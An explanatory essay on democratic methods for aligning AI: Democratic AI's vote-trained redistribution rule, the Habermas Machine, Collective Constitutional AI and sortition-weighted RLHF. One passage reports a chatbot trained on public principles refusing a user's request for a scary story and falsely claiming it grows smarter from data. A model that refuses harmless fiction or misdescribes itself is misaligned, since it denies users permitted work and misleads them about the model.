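A rule trained to win votes might take from one player and give to the other three, since three players can always outvote the fourth. Koster and colleagues raised this "tyranny of the majority" objection themselves in 2022.

The training target offers some protection because it was the number of votes, not elections won, so a fourth vote was worth as much as a third. But under the voting formula, the algorithm gains more by spending coins on undecided players than on those who are almost certain to vote for the rival rule. Paying an undecided player an extra amount equal to their starting coins raises the chance of their vote from 50% to 80%. If the player is already worse off than under the rival rule by three times that amount, the same payment raises the chance from about 1% to 6%.

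Koster and colleagues replied that the minority in their game was the rich player, and that the rich are also a minority in most societies. They added that developers could include safeguards for minorities in the training target, much as constitutions protect minorities from ordinary majorities. They also wrote in a summary for DeepMind's website that trading off the preferences of majorities and minorities needs more work.

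One rule in the experiment did sacrifice the minority. The researchers trained it on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings, and it gave little to the rich player and paid out mainly to the other three. When real people played under it, the rich players soon stopped contributing, the pot shrank, and the poorer players were worse off too. It lost the vote to the rule trained on imitations of real people.

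That is encouraging, but the protection extends only to minorities whose contributions the majority needs. In the most unequal groups, the rich player held 10 of the 16 coins, and everyone lost out when that player kept them out of the pot. A poor player among three rich ones could withhold little. The researchers never tested their rule on such a group, although the recorded games used to build the simulated players included 300 with starting amounts of 10, 9, 8 and 3. The worry is greater for language models, because users with unusual tastes contribute nothing that others would miss, and repeated retraining may gradually erase those tastes.

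The second reply looks workable. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) added a penalty for inequality to the AI manager's target in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, an earlier version of the trust-game study. In simulation, earnings became more equal as the penalty grew, but total earnings fell. Somebody still has to set the size of the penalty, which is the kind of value judgement that Democratic AI was supposed to take out of researchers' hands. Players could vote on the size, but then the same majority would decide how well to protect the minority.

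Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, also object to the name "Democratic AI". They argue that democracy also involves leadership, organised groups and argument, and that people may change their minds when they deliberate. An algorithm that adds up preferences leaves no room for these things. They make the same complaint about the food charity's project, though its participants saw one another's models. DeepMind's players could not talk, propose a third rule or amend either of the two on offer, and the researchers had chosen the rival rules. "Vote-maximising" would have been a more accurate name than "democratic". Koster and colleagues had described the method as a way to find candidate policies, with elected people deciding whether to use them. That answers the fear of government by AI, but the candidate policies still come from votes by players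 who haven't heard one another's reasons.

### When the rule changes the voters

Simulated voters have the same weakness as reward models. They are trained on recordings of people playing under earlier rules, and a new rule may lead people to behave in ways those recordings don't contain.

The preprint reports the simulated votes beside the real ones, so the two can be compared. The simulation ranked the three rival rules correctly, with strict egalitarian the easiest to beat and liberal egalitarian the hardest, but it predicted the close contest with liberal egalitarian much less accurately.

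| Starting coins | Predicted vote for the AI's rule | Actual vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The simulation predicted a near tie in all five kinds of group. Real voters clearly preferred the AI's rule when everyone started equal, and mostly rejected it when inequality was greatest. A developer who relied on the simulation would have released the rule for all five, wrongly including the most unequal kind, where fairness is most contentious.

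One cause may be the voting formula, which uses only payouts relative to starting coins. In the real votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, people's choices had a stronger statistical link with the number of coins they received than with this relative payout. Other factors that neither measure captured also influenced these votes.

Simulated players predicted behaviour better than simulated voters predicted approval. The simple rule with the exponent of 22 was new to the simulated players in the trust game, but they correctly predicted that it would match the AI on earnings and beat it on equality. People's contributions follow fairly regular patterns of give and take, while a vote between two similar rules can depend on small details.

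Another difficulty is predicting how people will behave over longer periods. *The AI Economist*, a study of tax policies designed by AI, describes how training becomes unstable when simulated workers and the tax-setter keep adapting to each other. DeepMind avoided this by freezing the simulated people while it trained the rule. They could react within a game but not develop new habits over many games, as real people might. The trust-game simulations predicted that the AI manager would keep the field going for 271 rounds on average, but no real group had played more than about 40 rounds in a game.

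The researchers tested for longer-term effects by having new groups play three games in a row. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained AI manager but fell under the proportional rule. So people didn't learn to exploit the AI, at least over three games.

Collecting new data from real people between rounds is the obvious remedy, and the trust-game study gives some support for it. The first AI manager only tied with the simple rule on earnings, but the one retrained on games under newer rules beat it. The researchers had also enlarged the networks and doubled the number of groups in the comparison, so the new data may not be the only reason for the better result. More rounds of the same small game also can't show what happens outside it. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) warns that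 a rule which looks fair within one pool may cause inequality or a collapse of cooperation when many pools overlap.

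## A model trained to write statements that groups endorse (the Habermas Machine)

Another DeepMind project let people express their views in words, unlike the investment game. Participants wrote opinions on political questions, such as whether to tax unhealthy food, and a language model tried to write a statement that the whole group could accept. In a later version, known as the Habermas Machine, participants also criticised the statement and received a revised one.

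### Two rounds of training

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built the first version from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model (*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, 2022). They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, of whom 1,524 helped train the model and the rest tested it. Participants worked in groups of four or five and had five minutes to write an opinion. The model combined the opinions into draft statements. Each participant then rated the drafts from 1 to 7, once for how much they agreed and once for how well written the draft was.

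The researchers trained the writing model on drafts rated high in quality, whatever position those drafts took, so that it would keep producing a range of positions. They used the agreement ratings to train a separate reward model. It takes one participant's opinion along with a draft and predicts how much that person would agree, whereas an ordinary reward model gives an answer one score for everybody. In use, the writing model produces 16 drafts, the reward model scores each one for every member of the group, and the group sees the draft with the highest average score.

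In the first round, Chinchilla wrote the drafts, guided only by instructions and a few examples. The researchers trained a writer model and a reward model on the ratings, used them to produce second-round drafts, then retrained both on the data from both rounds. The second round added 3,795 pairs of ratings to the original 6,639, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting which of two drafts a person would prefer rose by only about 1%. The writer model also improved slightly on an automatic test.

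Bakker and colleagues stopped after the second round because collecting data and training the models were expensive, and that round had brought a relatively small improvement. They put the cost of the study at about £46,000, much less than the commercial data contracts Lambert describes.

These diminishing returns are weak evidence that the model had converged, because the second round added fewer new ratings than the first and a smaller gain was to be expected. The researchers also didn't report asking people to compare statements from the two rounds, so it is unclear whether anyone would have noticed the difference. Inconsistent answers also limit how accurate such a model can be. Participants rated every draft twice, and about a third of those in the training sessions were so inconsistent that the researchers discarded their ratings.

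People preferred the finished model's statements to those of an untrained Chinchilla more than 70% of the time. In 41% of cases where a group had started out divided, the model produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with. The statements also depended on what participants had written. When the researchers secretly left out some participants' opinions, those participants agreed with the statement less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same.

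### How a group revises a statement

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues added the critiques and collected new training data from 2,473 people. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for a theory of how people reach agreement through free and rational discussion. It is meant to find "common ground". According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay about the project, this could be a statement of shared values or an account of where the group agrees and where it doesn't.

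Each question takes a group of about five people around 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. The writer produces 16 draft statements from the opinions.
3. The personalised reward model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners to show the group.
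5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it.
7. The machine writes new statements using the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. The participants rank these too.
8. Each participant says whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one.

The 2022 version averaged people's predicted scores. Averaging treats one person's 6 as equal to another's, and people can gain influence by exaggerating, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out. The Habermas Machine uses only the order in which each person ranks the statements, and combines these rankings using the Schulze method. This method compares the statements two at a time, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If there are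 only three statements, the method then in effect ignores the narrowest of these victories.

In the opening example, three of the five voters ranked the options A, B, C and the other two ranked them B, C, A. The Schulze method picks A, where the Borda count picked B. It also handles near-duplicates: if 15 of the 16 drafts are nearly the same, the sixteenth can't win just because the others split their supporters' votes.

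### Who controls what

The Habermas Machine involves two loops that are easy to confuse, because people write opinions and rank statements in both.

| | Training the model | Revising a statement |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The writer and the reward model | The wording of one statement |
| What participants contribute | Opinions, critiques and ratings, which become training data | Opinions, critiques and votes |
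| Who sees the result | Mostly other people, in later sessions | The same group, within minutes |
| Who decides when to stop | The researchers | The researchers, who allowed one revision |

Participants have real control over the wording of their group's statement but very little over the model itself. They can object to a sentence, see whether the machine has changed it, and vote for the old version if they like it better. Their ratings affect the model's training, but the researchers decided which ratings to use, what to train for and when to stop. Participants never had a chance to judge the retrained model and ask for something different. In this respect they were much like the paid workers who compare chatbot answers.

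Participants did not choose the questions either. A language model wrote thousands of them from examples by the researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objects that this puts an AI system in charge of the political agenda. That seems slightly overstated, since the researchers wrote the examples and checked the results.

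The revised statement gives participants a partial explanation, since they can check it against their own critiques. But they can't see the predicted rankings that determine which drafts reach them. A draft that somebody would have loved may be discarded because the reward model predicted that person's ranking wrongly. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* suggests showing people these predictions and letting them make corrections, which would make the machine more like the food charity's system, where participants could inspect their own models.

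### Did people like the statements?

The project had 5,734 participants. In one experiment, 439 of them formed 75 groups, and one member of each group acted as mediator. The mediators had some training and could earn a large bonus if their group liked their statements best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time.

This is a modest win over amateurs, in an experiment with no critique round. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but people still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The bigger practical advantage is probably speed, because the machine took seconds and people took several minutes.

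The critiques made more difference. In the three main experiments, which involved 1,692 people, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put more work into it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, one that received the critiques and one that didn't. People preferred the statements that took their critiques into account, so the critiques were useful.

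### Did their views come together?

Before and after the session, participants said how much they agreed with a position, such as "taxes are too high". The researchers measured each group's agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side. A group of five that splits four to one has a gap of 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

The gap grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves the gap by 40 points, so the average increase is equivalent to one person changing sides in one group out of five. In one of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

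Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statements, and their agreement didn't change. So the group statements seem to have increased agreement in a way that reading other people's opinions alone did not. It may not matter much that an AI wrote the statements, since Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won.

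Participants said their view had stayed the same after 60% of the discussions and had moved closer to the group's after 30%. Yet two-thirds of the time they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. Much of the agreement therefore seems to have come from wording that people could accept without changing their minds.

Minorities had some influence on the group statements. The researchers used a program that converts text into numbers to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight the minority's opinions had in the group's statement. That weight was 29% in the first statement, the same as the minority's average share of the group, and 36% in the revised one, which suggests that the minority's critiques affected the revision.

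Views nevertheless shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A minority can therefore lose members even when the statement's wording moves towards its view.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most of these people came from a website that recruits paid participants, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. These participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. As before, they endorsed the statements and preferred the revised versions, and agreement within the groups rose.

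Because every group discussed the same questions, Tessler and colleagues could also see whether opinion moved in the same direction across groups. They found some evidence that it did on five questions.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
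| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the first two rows but marginal for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was small enough to be due to chance.

This replication is useful, although the same team ran it. It also left out an important stage of a normal citizens' assembly, in which members hear from experts and learn the facts before they deliberate. The machine doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group may agree on something false.

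### Persuasion, vague wording or common ground?

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine had persuaded people of its own politics. The movement in the assembly could raise that suspicion, because a slanted model would also push every group in the same direction. The researchers checked whether groups that saw more statements on one side of their members' opinions moved further towards that side, and found no statistically clear link, either for the majority's side or for the "agree" side.

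That makes a crude bias unlikely. But the estimate for the assembly was slightly positive and fairly uncertain, so a small effect remains possible. The test also measured only which side a statement took, not how persuasive its arguments were. Participants gave their final ratings straight after the discussions, when a well-written summary was still fresh in their minds. A follow-up a month later could show whether they still held the same views.

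Another possibility is that people agreed because the statements had very little content. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for teaching people to find consensus, gives the example of a statement that wages should be fair. Nearly everyone can support it, including people who would set very different wages. The outside judges rated the Habermas Machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human ones, which counts against this explanation. But *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that in large groups, training for endorsement could produce short, bland statements. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) offers one way to check for this.

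An example from the 2022 study, which Bakker and colleagues picked at random from the divisive questions, points to a different problem. Three people considered whether to lower speed limits. One wanted lower limits because of pollution and road deaths. The other two thought the limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted lower limits in built-up areas. The model's statement was that current limits were appropriate but needed stricter enforcement near schools and other busy places, and that people should learn more about how speed affects fuel use and pollution.

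This statement is specific. It keeps the first person's concern about pollution but rejects what that person wanted to do about it. Someone might endorse such a statement because it shows that the group listened, or because the rest of it sounds sensible, and we can't tell which from a high rating. Tessler and colleagues accept that people may endorse a statement as the outcome of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. They regard this as a legitimate form of common ground, and in politics it often is, as long as nobody later presents the statement as everyone's opinion. Bakker and colleagues had warned about this misuse.

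The evidence seems to suggest that groups endorsed the statements mostly because the wording was acceptable, and to a lesser extent because members' opinions changed. But none of the groups was making a decision that would take effect. People may be less willing to accept a compromise, and more willing to misstate their opinions to influence the machine, when their own taxes depend on the result.

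### Giving minorities a veto

The extra weight for minorities is an average, so it doesn't protect any particular minority. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method is unsuitable for finding common ground because it lets a slim majority override everyone else. In its example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If the voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The method's protection against near-duplicates makes this worse, because the 99 neutral statements count for no more than one.

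The proposed alternative gives each group of voters veto power in proportion to its size. A group with 40% of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than 60% of the available statements to it. A group with a share *t* of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer more than a share 1 − *t* of the available statements to it.

Of the same five voters, the two who ranked A last make up 40%, so to block A they need to prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They prefer two of the three, or 67%, so they can block A, which the Schulze method would have chosen. The other three voters make up 60%, so to block B they would need to prefer more than 40% of the statements to it. They prefer only A, which is 33%. All five voters prefer B to C, so together they can block C, which leaves only B. In the earlier example, even 2% of the voters could block the insulting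 statement if they preferred the 99 neutral ones to it.

A language model can write an unlimited number of statements, so nobody can check them all. Chooi and colleagues prove that sampling statements and voters is enough to find a statement that nearly meets the condition, although halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many samples. In their tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that were far from meeting it. Language models did well when they wrote a common-ground statement directly, provided the researchers had fitted the models to the population.

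ChatGPT generated the preferences for those tests, so the tests don't show whether real groups would like the results. The veto also depends on the pool of available statements. If the model rarely writes anything a minority likes, the minority will prefer few statements to a bad one and have little power to block it. Even so, a guarantee seems better than a favourable average if people will use such statements to make decisions.

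### Should agreement be the goal?

Some critics accept the results but reject the aim. Palomo Hernández argues that the design overvalues agreement, keeps participation private and reduces people to writing and rating opinions. Participants never speak to one another, and the machine determines how each side is presented to the other. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, criticise the wider enthusiasm for technological fixes in citizens' assemblies. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

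Habermas said in 2025 that DeepMind's researchers had misunderstood his theory and seemed to be using his name for publicity, according to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post that relays a report in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name in future. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe develops the philosophical objection that Habermas doesn't treat consensus as a target for deliberation. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's worry as a conflict between optimising for consensus and letting people reason together freely.

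The project's defenders reply that a statement can record disagreement, and that the machine's output is a proposal for people to discuss, amend or reject. Privacy also prevents anyone from dominating the conversation and may make people more honest. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* reports that, in surveys after the discussions, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pressure to adopt a view. It also acknowledges that the process does little to build trust or empathy.

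This reply is convincing for a tool that drafts text, but less convincing for the Habermas Machine as it was trained. Its reward model predicts agreement, so a statement that describes a disagreement is selected only if people are expected to like it. A group that needs to understand why it is divided may be better served by a model trained for a different goal.

Adding an AI facilitator to a live discussion doesn't necessarily help. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed in a live chat how to divide money between charities, some with a language model as facilitator. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without the model, and people felt about equally heard. The task was quite different from writing a political statement, so this isn't a failed replication of the Habermas Machine, but it suggests that the benefits depend on what the AI does in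 the discussion.

*Habermolt* (2026) instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants must still find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. This is a real obstacle to using the Habermas Machine with large numbers of people. But participants could correct the machine in the critique round, and they would need another way to do so if their representatives wrote the critiques.

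## A chatbot trained on principles drafted by the public (Collective Constitutional AI)

People who used the Habermas Machine controlled the wording of a statement but had almost no say over the model that wrote it. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a way to train a model from a written list of principles. Ordinary people can shape the model by writing that list. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works on public involvement in technology.

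### Training from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without people labelling those answers by hand. RLHF typically needs tens of thousands of human comparisons, too many for anyone to read and work out what they jointly teach the model. They replaced the comparisons about harm with roughly ten principles in plain English, which they called a constitution.

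In the first stage of training, the researchers take a model that tries to help with any request and give it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the model to criticise its answer using one of the principles, and to rewrite it. The new answer is that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. The model revises each answer several times, using principles picked at random, and the researchers train a model on the final versions.

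In the second stage, this model writes two answers to each prompt, and an AI model chooses the one that better fits a given principle. The researchers use these choices in place of human ratings of harm, combine them with human ratings of helpfulness, train a reward model on the mixture, and continue as in RLHF.

Bai and colleagues trained a chatbot on written principles, and hired raters preferred it to models trained on human ratings of harm. But the researchers had picked the principles in a fairly improvised way, and they recommended that a wider group of people redevelop them.

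### What the public had to do

For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company to draft principles for training a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region. The researchers used two screening questions to admit only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. In trials without this filter, people had submitted confused or irrelevant statements.

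The participants may have resembled the country in age and income, but they paid more attention to AI than most people did. The researchers assumed that the filter would not distort the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by then. But far fewer people would have talked about it in the past month than had heard of it.

A web page invited them to "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and showed them statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". They could agree, disagree or pass. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. The process collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person. (The published average of 34 seems to be the number of votes per statement.)

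The Collective Intelligence Project then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training on principles could not achieve, which left 275 statements. Some removals were harder to justify than others. The organisation removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. It also removed a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records, according to Anthropic's blog post about the project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). That proposal was a political opinion about AI, and the exercise only covered opinions about how a chatbot should answer.

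### How Polis finds common ground

The voting took place on Polis, an open-source website that Taiwan's government had used to debate the regulation of Uber. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software sorts people into opinion groups:

1. It makes a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Where someone hasn't voted on a statement, the software fills in that statement's average.
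2. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, using the two directions in which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together.
3. It divides the map into two, three, four or five clusters and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

The Americans fell into two groups, with 708 and 386 members in data that probably still included some people whom the researchers later removed as invalid. Polis then gives every statement a score for what its makers call group-aware consensus. For each group, it estimates the probability that a member agrees:

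(votes to agree + 1) / (all votes + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate near one half when there are few votes. The score is the product of these probabilities across all groups.

Suppose there is a group of 70 people and a group of 30, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Agree in the group of 70 | Agree in the group of 30 | Agree overall | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement P | 70 | 20 | 90% | 71/72 × 21/32 = 0.65 |
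| Statement Q | 62 | 26 | 88% | 63/72 × 27/32 = 0.74 |

P has more support overall, but Q scores higher because a third of the smaller group does not support P. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only Q would have been included. With two groups, a statement needs about 85% support in each to pass, or somewhat less in one if the other is nearly unanimous.

Multiplying the groups' support rates can rank a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support above one that most of both groups support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the same group sizes, 70 and 30. If 60 people support a statement and they make up 60% of each group, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, leaving out the small correction. If 30 of them come from each group, it scores 0.43 × 1 = 0.43. This can't have distorted the results of Anthropic's experiment much, because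 no statement can score 0.723 with less than about 72% support in either group.

The division into groups matters more. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* says that even one small group can block a statement if its members are united against it, but the software must first recognise them as a group. If 20 of the 386 people in the smaller American group had opposed a principle, that group's agreement would have fallen by only about five percentage points. The proportional veto proposed for the Habermas Machine would not depend on software identifying the group.

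*The Structure of Bridging* proposes to drop fixed groups. Instead, each statement divides people into those who agree with it and those who don't, and a good statement has support on both sides of many such divisions. In one version, a statement scores well if its supporters disagree with each other about many other statements. In tests, the new measures changed much less than Polis's when votes were missing. That would have been useful here, since the average participant voted on at most about a seventh of the 275 statements.

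### From votes to 75 principles

People mostly agreed with each other. On the typical statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The researchers measured opinions only once, so the process can't have produced this agreement.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95. They did not base this cut-off on how much agreement is enough. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions, which gave 75 principles. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

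Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's principles beside the company's own 58. About half of the ideas overlap. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what a chatbot should do than what it shouldn't. Some entries are too vague to be much use, such as choosing the response with "the most good qualities".

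The principles omit controversial questions. One of the researchers' starting statements put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare, but neither had enough support in both groups. There is also no principle about free speech, marginalised communities or support for democracy, although the researchers had offered statements on all three. Even without such principles, the chatbot still has to answer questions where these values conflict, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left these trade-offs to the model.

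They and Anthropic are unusually open about the decisions they took after the voting ended:

| Decision | What the researchers did | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| How many statements to use | Matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution | Used all of them |
| What to do with repeated ideas | Merged them | Kept them, so that popular ideas came up more often |
| How much each principle counts | Treated all principles equally | Used those with more consensus more often in training |
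| How to word the principles | Rewrote the statements by hand | Put the original words into a fixed template |
| Which prompts to train on | Reused the prompts for Anthropic's constitution | Chosen prompts that fit the public's principles |

Anthropic thinks the last choice was probably a mistake. The prompts came from a collection meant to provoke harmful answers, so few were relevant to principles about subjects such as creativity or disability. The researchers also had to decide how much weight to give harmlessness relative to helpfulness. An early version replied to "hey" by apologising for its previous harmful responses, so they reduced the weight of the harmlessness data.

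Because the researchers published the votes, the code and a list of the statements they merged, a participant could trace a statement from the website to the final list of principles. Anthropic's policy memo on the project presents a set of values in plain language as a gain in transparency, and it is more transparent than a reward model. But nobody can trace a particular answer from the chatbot back to a principle.

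The web page had promised participants a part in the decisions of a leading AI lab, but their involvement ended with the vote. They could not approve the 75 principles, try the finished chatbot or change their votes after seeing how it behaved. Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples of a model's behaviour in future, so that they know what a principle leads to.

### How the two models differed

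The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another, the "standard" model, on Anthropic's. The rest of the training was the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness.

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
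| Harmlessness, rated by people (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The public's principles did not make the model less capable. The difference in harmlessness was 22 Elo points, which is only just statistically significant and means that raters would prefer the standard model about 53% of the time. The raters were hired workers, not the people who wrote the principles.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The test measures whether a model relies on stereotypes when asked questions that can't be answered from the information given. The public model was less biased in all nine categories, including age, race and disability, though Anthropic calls the difference small. The disability result fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic's staff could have written the same principle, and it could have had the same effect, but the public noticed that it was missing.

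On political questions, both models gave answers slightly closer to those of liberals than of conservatives, and the public model was no more balanced than the standard one. The public model's answers were also two to three percentage points less similar than the standard model's to those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model, whose principles came from a public that asked for impartiality, refused more often to give an opinion, which people don't usually do in surveys.

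Some of the public model's answers show how a principle can lead to a bad response. One principle on the public's list favours the response that is "least scary", and the model refused to tell a scary story when a user asked for one. The people who voted for that principle probably didn't mean it to apply to fiction. Another principle favours responses that show learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied, "The more data I'm exposed to, the smarter I become!" The standard model correctly said that it did not learn from experience. But the public model explained why the moon landings were real, while the standard model claimed to have no view.

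The researchers picked prompts that would bring out such differences, so the examples don't show how common they are. The researchers also didn't directly test whether either model followed its constitution. This is a large gap in the evidence, because the method depends on the principles controlling the models' behaviour.

### Choosing the raters by lot

Developers who use human ratings can also look for a more representative set of raters. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow sortition from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by lot within quotas so that the group resembles the population. They took 57,750 comparisons of chatbot answers from 1,394 people whose backgrounds were on record, and used them to train several versions of the same model:

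- The **panel** version used only 145 raters, drawn by lot to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status.
- The **weighted** version used everyone's comparisons, but gave each rater a weight equal to their chance of being drawn for the panel.
- The **US subset** version used 230 raters whom the dataset's creators had already selected to represent the United States.
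- The **everyone** version used all the comparisons without weights.

The test used the constitution that the American public had written in 2023. GPT-5.2, a model from OpenAI, wrote 40 questions for each of the 75 principles. It then ranked the answers from all four versions and the untrained model, five times per question. The table gives the average Borda points per ranking, from 0 for always coming last to 4 for always coming first. Model sizes are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

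| Version | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US subset | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Weighted | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Untrained | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The versions ranked in the same order at every model size. At 8 billion parameters, the panel version beat the everyone version 62% of the time, and the weighted version beat the everyone version 52% of the time. Sana and colleagues conclude that representative raters bring a model closer to the public's values, and that the benefit grows with model size. The weighted version's lead over the everyone version did roughly double, from 0.04 to 0.08, but the panel version's lead was larger at 3 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

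Sana and colleagues prove that training on the weighted comparisons has the same objective, on average, as training on all the panels the lottery could have drawn. If representativeness were the main cause of the panel's better results, the weighted version should have done about as well as the panel. Puzzlingly, it was hardly better than using everyone.

Repetition may partly explain the results. All the versions had the same number of training steps, so training went through the panel's 5,737 comparisons about 20 times and the full set only twice. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel and US subset versions with fewer steps, and their ranking stayed the same, but training still went through the panel's comparisons about 12 times. A version trained on comparisons from 145 raters picked without quotas would have helped to settle this. The small advantage of the weighted version is better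 evidence, because it used the same comparisons as the everyone version, but the weighting also stopped people who had rated more answers from having more influence.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States. The rest took part from Britain and elsewhere, filling American quotas for age or religion. A person's background is only a rough guide to their values, and a British Protestant seems a poor substitute for an American one. GPT-5.2 judged the answers without any human judges, so the ranking reflects its interpretation of the public's principles.

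### Who writes the constitution now

Anthropic went back to writing its constitution in-house. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, is mostly by Amanda Askell, with large parts by Joe Carlsmith and contributions from colleagues, outsiders and several Claude models. Askell and Carlsmith call the document the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and expect to keep revising it.

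The new document mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, and it sets out which considerations should usually take priority when they conflict. This addresses the trade-offs that the public's list left open, but the document is harder to put to a vote, because people need longer to judge a long argument about when safety should come before ethics than a statement like "The AI should be kind". Anthropic also wrote the document more for Claude than for human readers, and prioritised precision over accessibility.

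In May, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reported that the company had sought feedback from people in different fields and traditions while writing the constitution, and had since met scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One discussion, about how mentors help people to act on their values, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Claude misbehaved markedly less on several of the company's internal tests, but Anthropic doesn't yet know whether the reminder or just pausing was responsible.

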